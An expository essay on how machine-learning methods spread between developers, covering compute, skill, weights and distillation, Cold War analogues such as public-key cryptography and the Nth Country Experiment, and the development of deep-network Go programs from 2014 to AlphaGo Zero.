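# How machine-learning methods spread, and why one developer rarely keeps a capability to itself

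## What spreads when a machine-learning method spreads

Machine learning is the branch of computer science concerned with programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In the field's recent history, when one organisation has shown that a general method works, others have often built something comparable within months or a few years. Organisations trying to match a new capability may lack the idea behind it, the skill to make the idea work, data, computing hardware, or a copy of a file. How hard it is for them to catch up depends on which of these they lack, because some move between organisations far more easily than others.

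### Networks, weights and compute

Nearly all the systems at issue are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple processing units arranged in layers. Each unit passes numbers to units in the next layer, and every connection has a strength, a number called a weight. Training sets the weights automatically. The network makes a prediction about an example, such as the next word of a text, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This cycle repeats over an immense number of examples. The trained network is called a model, and anyone with its weights and enough hardware can run it.

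Compute is the computation used to train or run a model, measured in arithmetic operations or chip time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, says that for the largest models, the first and most compute-intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger and stronger.

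A method, a system and a capability are different things, though they are easily confused. A method is a general way of building systems, such as combining a neural network with tree search, in which a program explores possible sequences of moves before each decision and devotes most of its computation to the promising ones. A system is one specific product of a method, such as AlphaGo, the Go program from the London company DeepMind. A capability is what the finished system can do, such as AlphaGo's ability to beat professional players. A rival without access to the original system can still use the method, and may also reach the same capability by a different one. A developer can therefore keep a system private and still find that others have the capability.

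### What a comparable system takes

Ideas are usually the easiest thing to copy. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines how developers might protect their techniques from theft. Some of these techniques are large, such as a custom training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code, while others can be explained in a few sentences of conversation. The important ones are not always large. Experts at the study's workshop said that the mechanism underlying the transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

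Engineering skill is harder to obtain. Much of it is tacit knowledge that people learn by practice or from colleagues because written descriptions leave it out. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) examined nine language models, including GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI described in May 2020, and others of similar design. Cottier estimated that skill and money can partly substitute for each other. A developer with about $10 million to spend on compute could reproduce GPT-3 with about four people who had a combined two years of full-time experience training large models, because the budget left room for failed runs. With about $2 million, the developer would need talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had.

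Rethink Priorities estimated that assembling GPT-3's raw training text cost roughly $660,000. Total compute for a typical project of this kind cost about 31 times as much as that, and about 16 times as much as the salaries, though both ratios are very uncertain. After the first stage of training, developers now also refine a model on specially prepared examples and reward it for good answers, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as highly labour-intensive. Good examples are worth money, which is one reason other developers are tempted to use a strong model's outputs.

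Compute is the ingredient that a follower cannot copy. The follower has to buy or rent the chips and pay for the electricity, and the same report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. In Cottier's case studies, lack of compute held followers back most, followed by lack of skill.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested the point on a larger scale. They took 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, to its training compute, release period and developer. Among the most capable models of the day, compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance. The top scorer of the last period used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute as the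 top scorer of the first.

The same regression gives a different result below the frontier. The compute that major developers needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold, and the most efficient developer got about 61 times as much out of each unit of compute as small developers did. So some developers do have private techniques, which matter most for building small, cheap models. It is unclear how private these techniques are, because the developer effect in Mertens and colleagues' equation combines secret methods, better datasets and training on a stronger teacher model, which may belong to someone else. The finding also rests mainly on one benchmark, although a repeat on a mathematics benchmark gave similar results.

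Better methods gradually lower the compute barrier. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute needed for language models to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer who waits two years needs an eighth of the compute that the pioneer used. By then the pioneer will usually have moved on to a much bigger training run, so leading at the frontier can still take a lot of compute even as reproducing an existing capability takes much less.

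Someone who has a model's finished weights can do without most of this list, because the data, skill and compute have already gone into them. That is why RAND, in its earlier report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), called them a developer's "crown jewels". Copying the file costs next to nothing. Running it costs more, but far less than training did. Rethink Priorities estimates that one strong computer-science graduate with three months to prepare could run BLOOM, an openly available model of about GPT-3's size, for a day on $240 of compute and get 150 million words out of it. Having the file does not enable someone to build the next model, however. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that stolen weights are useful at once to almost any competent thief, whereas a stolen training method can improve every later model, but only for someone who has the compute, data and engineers to apply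 it.

### Channels

Developers often publish more than the ideas behind a method. In every case that Rethink Priorities studied, they published the network's design and training details. Cottier estimated that disclosing the full list of training settings saves a follower about 8 per cent of the compute cost of replication (his range is 1 to 20 per cent). Datasets, smaller models and software tools also help, and each release makes the next model easier to build, a process he calls a diffusion cascade. A developer who withholds a model's weights but publishes everything else therefore still makes it easier for others to build a similar one.

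Even an announcement with no technical content can help rivals a surprising amount, because they learn from it that the capability is possible and that money spent pursuing it will not be wasted. Before GPT-3, Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, the data and the hardware. Cottier thinks they lacked only the insight that language models of this kind were so useful and improved so predictably with size. He ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped followers up. Some methods are also visible in the product. Anyone who uses a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, can grasp the general approach, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

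Research groups read the same literature and buy similar chips, so two of them may reach the same result independently, without any leak. Rethink Priorities guessed that if OpenAI had not published, another group would have found either GPT-3's capabilities or the regularities behind them in about six months, with a range of one to eighteen months. That is a judgement about something that never happened, and Cottier saw little sign of independent discovery in the actual cases. If the guess is roughly right, keeping the method secret would have delayed other groups by months.

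Staff who change employers take their ideas with them, along with tacit knowledge that no paper contains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat departures as a security problem and recommend formal exit procedures, because one knowledgeable employee can be enough to leak a technique. But a former employee can help a new employer without stealing anything. Someone who has spent years learning why large training runs fail will be better at the next one, wherever it takes place.

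An open-weight model is one whose developer has released its weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits such models with large benefits for research and for people with few resources, but notes that the developer cannot recall them and that users can remove their safeguards more easily. Weights can also reveal something about the method.

Distillation works even when the teacher model's weights are private, because a customer can collect the model's answers and train another model on them. Developers are now in dispute over this practice. Some researchers have refined capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. Distillation requires an existing teacher, so it helps developers who are behind catch up but cannot by itself take them past the frontier.

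Theft can target ideas, data or weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain a developer's techniques. The experts they consulted rated the methods that rely on people, such as exploiting careless talk and cultivating insiders, as highly feasible even for weak attackers. Cottier left theft out of his 2022 account because it did not seem to have played a part up to then. But successful thieves seldom reveal their thefts, so the absence of known cases is only weak evidence that none occurred.

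| Channel | Idea | Engineering skill | Data | Finished weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | yes | some, through code and settings | sometimes | no |
| News that something works | in outline | no | no | no |
| Independent discovery | found afresh | no | no | no |
| Staff who change employer | yes | yes | no | no |
| Released weights | in part | no | no | yes |
| Training on another model's outputs | little | no | yes | no |
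| Theft | possible | little | possible | possible |

The table has no column for compute because none of these channels supplies it. A sponsor can lend compute, and sponsorship ranked second, after publicity, among the factors that sped up development of the models in Rethink Priorities' study. Without a sponsor, the follower pays for the compute, unless it can get finished weights and skip the training run.

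### Knowing, building and using

Saying that a capability "has spread" can mean that another developer knows the method, that another developer has a comparable system, or that almost anyone can use one. These events can happen years apart. OpenAI described GPT-3's method in May 2020, and by December of that year DeepMind had a better model, Gopher. Researchers outside the companies could not get the weights of a model of equal quality until May 2022, when Meta offered OPT-175B to approved applicants. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that every publicly known model of this class came from a company with a stake in machine learning and more than $10 million in capital, sometimes with an academic or state partner. But he thought that hundreds to thousands of people had the means to run one themselves.

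People can use a model through an online service or by running a downloaded copy. An online service lets many people use a model whose weights very few hold. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 this way and kept the weights itself. A company that does this can refuse a request or close an account, while someone running a downloaded copy doesn't need the company's permission.

Many benchmarks have a ceiling, and once the leader is close to it, a follower will close the gap in scores even if the leader is far ahead at things the benchmark doesn't measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) discusses earlier work showing that models with small and large budgets converge in this way on common measures of performance. The paper describes the evidence on the gap beyond those measures as sparse, ambivalent, and dependent on how much one values each level of capability.

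According to the same paper, very large expenditures for now let a handful of companies offer stronger capabilities than anyone else, but if the gap shrinks, frontier-level capabilities may spread very widely. It is hard to say which outcome is better, because a small number of holders is easier to oversee than a large one but also has more power over everyone else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the choice between spreading such techniques and controlling them highly contested, and add that the right answer may change as AI systems acquire new capabilities.

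## Secret techniques before deep learning, 1940s to 1990s

Governments and firms tried to keep techniques from their rivals long before deep learning. Copying a technique usually takes the idea, the skill and the materials, but in a few Cold War cases, one of these mattered far more than the others.

### An idea found twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, usually by sending it with a trusted courier. Public-key cryptography lets people who have never met agree on a key over a phone or data line, even if someone is tapping the line.

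James Ellis, an engineer at Britain's signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, proposed what he called "non-secret encryption" in an internal report of January 1970. According to *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998), Ellis was inspired by an unknown researcher at Bell Telephone Laboratories who had suggested during the Second World War that the person receiving a call could add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver could subtract it because he knew what he had added. The sender needed no key. Ellis thought that digital messages should allow something similar, but he had no mathematical procedure for it. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974.

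In Williamson's procedure, two people openly agree on a prime number, say 23, and a base, say 5. The first picks a secret number, 7, raises 5 to the seventh power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, which is 17. The second picks 3, does the same and sends 10. The first then raises 10 to the seventh power, and the second raises 17 to the third. After dividing by 23, both get a remainder of 14, which is their shared key. An eavesdropper who has seen 23, 5, 17 and 10 has to work backwards to one of the secret numbers. That is easy with numbers this small, but nobody knows a practical way to do it on an ordinary computer when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. Anyone with the right mathematical training can use the procedure after hearing it once, without special equipment.

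GCHQ published none of this. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published the method that Williamson had found, and in 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described one equivalent to Cocks's. Academic researchers were about two years behind Williamson, four behind Cocks and six behind Ellis. Diffie and Hellman did not know of the British work, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. The order of events fits that account, because GCHQ found Cocks's method before Williamson's and the academics found them in the reverse order. GCHQ did not disclose its claim until December 1997, when it began to release six papers written between 1970 and 1987. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted that the two groups had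 made the discovery in parallel.

GCHQ thus kept Ellis's idea secret for nearly 28 years, but outsiders rediscovered it after about six. Nobody can say how typical this is, because historians do not hear about a discovery that an agency never declassifies and no outsider ever makes. Rediscovery is therefore over-represented among the known cases.

American officials tried to restrain the academics after they had begun publishing. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, warned the engineers' professional body IEEE that publishing work on cryptography might break arms-export rules. Hellman presented his group's results at a conference that October anyway. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had sought to patent, but it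 withdrew the order within months after protests. By 1981, when the two founding papers had been in university libraries for years, a study group of the American Council on Education was recommending a voluntary scheme for researchers to send papers to the NSA for comment before publication.

### Skill that papers leave out

The physicists the sociologist Harry Collins studied in the early 1970s had the idea from the start but still struggled. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) argued that all knowledge rests partly on tacit rules that may be impossible to write down. In his example, a teacher can name the week he taught a pupil to solve equations, but not the week he taught the pupil to use symbols.

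His case was the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. The hard part of building one is keeping the electrical discharge through the gas even, because at that pressure it tends to break down into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one early in 1968, had a better version by that autumn, and kept both secret for two years. When it announced the device in early 1970, nobody else had run a gas laser above about half an atmosphere, although many laboratories were trying to go higher. Other laboratories had the money and materials to copy it. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, much of it for parts that any laser laboratory already had, and someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

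Yet Collins reported in his 1985 book *Changing Order* that no scientist got the laser working from written sources alone, and that everyone who succeeded had picked up something essential through personal contact. In a *Physics Today* Q&A, he gave an example of what the documents left out. A newcomer working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand the large, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire to the top electrode would then be too long, so its inductance (its resistance to a sudden change in current) would be too high for the laser to fire. A visitor to a working laboratory would have seen the capacitor hanging in a metal frame close to the electrode.

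A TEA laser either works or it does not, so Collins had an unusually clear test of whether someone had acquired the skill. But the delay was short. By 1974 many laboratories had built their own versions and two or three firms were selling them, so a buyer no longer needed the skill. Other skills have spread much more slowly. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows a Russian measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire crystals. Western groups did not repeat it until the summer of 1999, some 20 years later, and Collins attributed at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

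MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if designing a weapon depends on skills that people hold, and those people retire without training successors, the documents they leave behind will not be enough. Nuclear weapons would then have been uninvented in an important, though qualified, sense, and a country that wanted them again would partly have to reinvent them. The two sociologists drew on the history of the first bomb, which they retold for general readers in The Independent. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, expected producing the plutonium or enriched uranium to be the hard part. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel prize, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with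 several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

### The Nth Country Experiment

Thirty years earlier the American government had run a test that seems to suggest the opposite. After France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, analysts began to worry about an "Nth country", meaning any further state that might build a bomb. In the spring of 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, in California, began testing how far such a country could get without secret information. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, has published what the government has declassified about the project.

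Livermore chose two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could read only open literature but could use the laboratory's computers for calculations. The committee that supervised them communicated with them only in writing, so that its members' reactions wouldn't give anything away. The laboratory had planned on one year, but the work took until the end of 1966, about three person-years, and a hypothetical test followed in April 1967. The laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could produce a credible weapon design from public sources. Robert Fulton of the State Department, in *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, told colleagues that the results had fairly serious implications for arms control.

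The experimenters knew that a nuclear weapon could be built, just as the developers who followed GPT-3 knew that such a model could be built. The experimenters cited this knowledge as an advantage over the physicists of the 1940s. They also had two decades of published work in nuclear physics and related fields.

The experiment weakens the case for uninvention, though how much is debatable. People with no experience of weapons, and no contact with anyone who had it, produced a design that experts took seriously. But nobody built the weapon Dobson and Selden designed, so the experiment could not show how hard it would have been to make. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, and ranked these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. He also thought that blueprints might convey some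 basic facts but that understanding was much harder to transfer. He considered it a mistake to suppose that the bomb had a secret one country could hand to another on a few sheets of paper.

A weapon design is no use without plutonium or enriched uranium. A cost study attached to the Livermore report found that producing plutonium would be the main expense of an Nth country's weapon. A typical estimate was $60 million for the facilities and about $10 million a year to run them, including the pay of several hundred people. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a paper in the Central Intelligence Agency's journal, Dennis lists enriched uranium or plutonium first among many requirements, including specialists, processing plants and institutions able to run a big construction project.

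The National Security Archive still calls access to fissile material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments can control this material more easily than physicists' knowledge, because the plants that produce it are large and expensive and inspectors can measure what goes in and what comes out. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, therefore requires states without nuclear weapons to let international inspectors check that material from their civil programmes is not going into weapons. In machine learning, the nearest counterpart to fissile material is advanced chips.

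President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Today there are nine. Controls on nuclear material helped keep the number low, but so did alliances, and many governments that could have built a bomb decided not to. It is therefore hard to say how much the controls achieved by themselves.

### What copying costs a firm

Cold War laboratories are unusual, because most techniques belong to companies whose rivals want to sell something similar. In a study published in 1985, the American economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 US firms how quickly information reached their competitors. The firms reported that, on average, rivals knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, and had the details of how it worked within about a year. A later study, *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, used citations instead and found longer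 lags, most often 3.3 years for scientific findings to pass from one firm to another and 4.8 years for technology. A citation shows that someone has used an idea, which may happen long after they first heard of it, so both sets of figures can be right.

A competitor that knows how a product works still needs time and money to develop its own version. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, studied how much of each was needed for 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. Competitors had already imitated 34 of the products, and the innovating firms supplied estimates for the other 14. On average, imitation cost about 65 per cent as much as the original development and took about 70 per cent as long, counted from the start of the imitator's own research.

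Imitation costs varied widely around the average. For about half the products, imitation cost either less than 40 per cent of the original outlay or more than 90 per cent. For about one in seven, it cost at least as much as the original innovation. Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, explained that in many of those cases the innovator had know-how from long experience with related products, which does not appear in patents and which rivals could not easily get, at least for a time. Collins found the same obstacle to copying lasers, and these figures give an idea of what it cost imitators.

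Patents made less difference than one might expect. Competitors imitated 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years of their introduction. Firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11 per cent, but by about 30 per cent for prescription drugs, which competitors could otherwise analyse and copy cheaply. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have helped imitators, because the firm would have had to disclose information it was keeping secret.

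Most of these were ordinary commercial products, and the firms copying them were established companies in the same line of business. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that the most advanced weapons are harder to copy. International-relations scholars have generally assumed that a rising power has an "advantage of backwardness", because it can take over what the leader has already paid to discover. Gilli and Gilli argue that military technology has become so complex that this advantage has largely gone. Before the First World War, Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* within a few years. China has struggled to match American stealth fighters, even though industrial espionage and global communications should have made copying easier. In War on the Rocks, they explained that a tiny flaw can make a whole aircraft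 fail or leave it open to enemy countermeasures, so building one takes years of testing and refinement. A country that steals the files still has to do that work.

The two cases are a century apart and differ in much besides complexity, so comparing them gives only limited support to the argument. What counts as catching up is also disputed. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) addresses Professor Robert Farley's objection that China, though behind the United States in stealth, is ahead of everyone else. A country in that position has not reached the frontier, but it has acquired most of what its neighbours would worry about.

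Machine learning also depends on ideas, skill and scarce hardware. If rivals lack the ideas, secrecy will hold them back for a few years at most. If they lack skill, the leader's advantage lasts until enough trained people have moved elsewhere. If they lack hardware, governments can count it and withhold it. Finding out which shortage actually held followers back requires looking at particular systems, and the first good test came from the game of Go.

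## Deep networks and tree search in Go, 2014 to 2017

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent surrounds it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. In 2014, 17 years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, the best Go programs were only as good as very strong amateurs. Most of the techniques that later let programs beat the best Go players were already public, and several groups were combining them at about the same time.

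### Why chess methods failed

A classical chess program searches through sequences of its own moves and the opponent's replies. At the limit of its lookahead, it scores each position with a formula, then works backwards, assuming that both sides choose what is best for them. This works only if there are few enough moves to try and the formula is a good guide to who is winning.

Go has many more possible moves per turn than chess, and its positions are harder to score. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, put the number of possible moves in a chess position at around fifty. In Go the first player has 361, and the number usually stays in the hundreds until late in the game. Counting the pieces gives a chess program a fair idea of who is ahead, but counting stones is a poor guide in Go because one extra stone can decide whether a large group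 survives. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, noted that many researchers had concluded that nobody could write or train a good scoring function for Go.

### What tree search already did

From 2006, Go programmers used Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing many games from it to the end. In each simulation, the program starts at the current position and follows the tree of positions it has already examined, choosing each move by a fixed rule. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, it adds that position and finishes the game with random or nearly random moves, in what is called a playout. It then updates the record of wins and losses for every move along the path. After thousands of simulations, it plays the move it has tried most often.

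The rule for choosing moves has to balance moves that have done well so far against moves that the search has hardly tried. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, write the usual rule, called UCT, as choosing the move with the largest value of

Q + c · √( log(total visits) / (1 + N) )

Q is the move's average result so far, N is how many times the search has tried it from this position, and total visits is how many times the search has tried any move from this position. The constant c sets the weight of the second term. That term shrinks each time the search tries the move and grows slowly while the search tries others, so the program keeps returning to neglected moves but spends most of its effort on the good ones.

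Programmers soon added learned knowledge to tree search. By 2007, Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone was using common patterns from experts' games to predict where an expert would play, and it used these predictions to guide its search. But according to Maddison and colleagues, the predictions matched the expert's move only 35 per cent of the time.

Neural networks had also been used in Go before 2014. In 1994 one group trained a small convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors to every part of the board, by having it play against itself. In 2008 another group trained a convolutional network to predict expert moves. It was about as accurate as Crazy Stone at this, but it played poorly. Both networks had few layers. From 2012 much deeper convolutional networks greatly reduced errors in image recognition, and a Go board is easy to treat as a small image.

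### Three groups with the same plan

Two groups published deep networks for Go in December 2014. At the University of Edinburgh, Clark and Storkey trained an eight-layer network on 14.7 million positions, each paired with the move an expert had played. Training took four days on a single graphics card. Maddison and colleagues, who worked at the University of Toronto, DeepMind and Google Brain, trained a 12-layer network on about 27 million positions, using 50 graphics processors for the main stage. They learned of the Edinburgh project only after doing their own research, and they acknowledged in a footnote that Clark and Storkey had independently adopted a similar approach. Both groups used game records from KGS, a public Go server.

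A third group, at Facebook, began work on its program, Darkforest, in May 2015, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017). A first version was playing on KGS by the end of August, and Tian and Zhu (2015) described the program in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* that November. They trained a 12-layer network to predict the next three moves instead of one. Training took about two weeks on four graphics processors in one machine.

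Amateur Go ranks run from 30 kyu, for a beginner, up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to 7 dan. Professionals have their own scale above that. In the table, each network plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability, without looking ahead. GNU Go is a traditional program, and Pachi is a free program that uses tree search, run here with 100,000 playouts per move.

| Network, without search | Expert moves predicted | Games won against GNU Go | Games won against Pachi | Rank |
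|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Storkey, December 2014 | 41–44% | 85–91% | not tested | about 4–5 kyu (estimate) |
| Maddison and colleagues, December 2014 | 55% | 97% | 11% | not given |
| Tian and Zhu, strongest version | about 57% | 100% | 73% | 3 dan |

Tian and Zhu's network predicted experts' moves only about two percentage points better than DeepMind's, yet it beat Pachi more than six times as often. A few critical moves decide many games, and a network can miss them all while scoring well on average. Prediction accuracy alone therefore made the two groups look much closer than they were.

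All three groups saw that the network should be combined with a tree search. Clark and Storkey called this "the most obvious next step" and proposed running the network on a graphics processor alongside the search, using its output to choose which moves to consider first. Maddison and colleagues had already built a combined program. Their network was too slow to keep up with the search, processing about 850 positions a second while the search ran 47,000 playouts a second. They let the search continue without waiting and added the network's output when it arrived. With 100,000 playouts a move, the combined program beat the network alone in 87 per cent of games.

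Tian and Zhu made the search wait for the network, which was slower but ensured that the network had assessed every position before the search went deeper. With 75,000 playouts a move, Darkforest held a steady 5-dan rank on KGS, level with the best commercial programs. With 110,000, it came third in the server's January 2016 tournament. But adding a search of only 1,000 playouts a move cut their strongest network's win rate against a weaker setting of Pachi from 94 to 80 per cent, and it took 5,000 playouts to raise the rate to 95. Tian and Zhu suspected that a short search improved the program's local tactics but worsened its judgement of the whole board.

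### AlphaGo

On 28 January 2016 DeepMind described its own program, AlphaGo, in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). AlphaGo combined policy networks, which select moves, with value networks, which evaluate positions. Silver and Huang had both worked with Maddison on the 2014 paper. AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil. Silver and colleagues noted that no program had beaten a professional on the full-sized board before, and that people had expected this to take at least another decade. Later in 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one.

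A policy network takes a position and gives each possible move a probability. DeepMind first trained one to imitate expert moves in 30 million positions from human games, much as the earlier groups had done. It then had the network play against itself and adjusted the weights with a standard algorithm called REINFORCE, which makes moves more likely if they led to a win and less likely if they led to a loss.

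DeepMind's value network took a position and estimated who would win. Many researchers had thought such a scoring function unobtainable. DeepMind trained the network on the results of self-play games. Neighbouring positions in one game are nearly identical and share a result, so a network trained on all of them could memorise games. To avoid this, DeepMind used only one position from each game.

In the search, the policy network reduced the number of moves the program had to consider, and the value network reduced how far ahead it had to look. The search scored each new position with a weighted average of the value network's estimate and the result of a quick playout. A simpler move predictor running on ordinary processors guided the search until the policy network had finished its calculation.

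Darkforest had no value network, and it used its policy network more crudely than AlphaGo did, to draw up a shortlist. It took the most likely moves until their probabilities added up to 80 per cent, then ignored the probabilities and let the ordinary UCT rule choose among those moves. AlphaGo also had more hardware. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, a post on DeepMind's website, report that the version that beat Fan Hui used 176 graphics processors, while Tian and Zhu ran their tests on single machines. On DeepMind's Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, that version was rated at roughly 3,100 and Crazy Stone at 1,900. Nobody has worked out how much of the advantage came from the value network and how much from the hardware.

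After AlphaGo's publication, Tian and Zhu tried to build something like its fast move predictor. Theirs was slightly more accurate, at 25.1 per cent against AlphaGo's 24.2, though on a different set of games. But in their program it worked less well than the handwritten rules they had borrowed from Pachi. They had matched AlphaGo's published accuracy without getting the same benefit, much like the laser builders Collins studied.

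### AlphaGo Zero's simpler loop

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, was stronger than AlphaGo and had fewer parts. Silver and Hassabis explain that it learned without human games and took only the stones on the board as input, whereas earlier versions also used a few features designed by engineers. AlphaGo Zero replaced the separate policy and value networks with one network that had two outputs, and it used no playouts.

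The network starts with random weights and plays games against itself. Before each move, the program runs a tree search in which the network supplies the probability of each move and the estimated value of each new position. The program then chooses its move according to the share of the search's visits that went to each option. When the game is over, every position has two labels, the visit shares from the search and the final result. Training adjusts the network to predict both, and the updated network guides the searches in the next games.

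The loop works because looking ahead usually produces better moves than the network's first guess. Training teaches the network to guess those moves without a search, so the next search starts from better guesses and can find still better moves. This resembles distillation, except that the teacher is the same network with extra time to search, so the student's progress does not stop at the level of an existing player.

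Tian and Zhu had come close to this idea 20 months before DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. In the conclusion of the February 2016 revision of their paper, they suggested adjusting the network's weights whenever the search chose a different move from the one the network had proposed.

The search in AlphaGo Zero chooses the move with the largest value of

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

The new quantity is P, the probability that the network gives the move. Suppose that c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits from a position. Move A has a Q of 0.50 and a P of 0.40, and the search has tried it 60 times. Move B has a Q of 0.45 and a P of 0.30, and the search has tried it 9 times. The other 31 visits went to moves with lower scores. The square root of 100 is 10, so the scores are:

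- A: 0.50 + 0.40 × 10 / 61 = 0.566
- B: 0.45 + 0.30 × 10 / 10 = 0.750

The search explores B next, even though A has the better average and the network rates A higher. B's average rests on only nine visits, so it could easily be wrong, while A already has 60 visits and one more would add little. If B's average stayed at 0.45, the search would choose B 17 times in a row before going back to A. If B did better than expected, the search would keep exploring it.

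Under the older UCT rule, the search eventually tries every move, however implausible. Here P scales the bonus, so a move that the network gives a probability of one in a thousand gets a bonus of only 0.01 after 100 visits, even if the search has never tried it. This saves a lot of work on a board with hundreds of legal moves, but the search may never find a good move to which the network gives a low probability. To counter this, DeepMind added random noise to the probabilities at the start of each search during training.

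The formula also came from earlier work. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (Czech and colleagues, 2020) traces it to a 2011 paper by Rosin and says that DeepMind refined the formula. Grill and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, described it as handcrafted and only partly understood. They showed that the share of visits it gives each move approximates the solution to a well-defined problem, which is to find probabilities that favour moves with high Q without straying too far from P. The pull towards P weakens as visits add up. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) calls this a justification in hindsight. For years, programmers could copy the formula and get good results without a theory of why it worked.

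Training minimises a single quantity, the loss, which Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) set out in *ELF OpenGo*, a paper on Facebook's later reconstruction of the method:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π · log p + k · ‖θ‖²

In the first term, z is the result of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the result the network predicted. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to win, the term is 0.64, and training raises the prediction for similar positions. The second term, summed over all the moves, compares π, the share of visits a move received, with p, the probability the network gave it, and is smallest when the two match. If the search in the example had stopped at 100 visits, move A's share would have been 0.60 and B's 0.09, so training would raise the network's probability for A from 0.40 and lower its probability for B from 0.30. The last term penalises large weights, which discourages the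 network from memorising its examples. In this term, θ stands for all the weights and k is a small constant.

DeepMind also tested each new version of the network in 400 games against the current one, and adopted it only if it won at least 55 per cent. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to nil. After 40 days it was stronger than Master, a later version that had beaten the world number one, Ke Jie. AlphaGo Zero ran on four of Google's TPUs, chips designed for neural networks, while the version that played Lee Sedol had used 48.

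### Expert Iteration

In May 2017, before AlphaGo Zero appeared, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) at University College London published nearly the same training loop in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. (This is Zheng Tian, not Yuandong Tian of Facebook.) The team called their method Expert Iteration and compared it to the way people learn a game, in which slow analysis gradually improves quick intuition and better intuition makes the analysis more productive.

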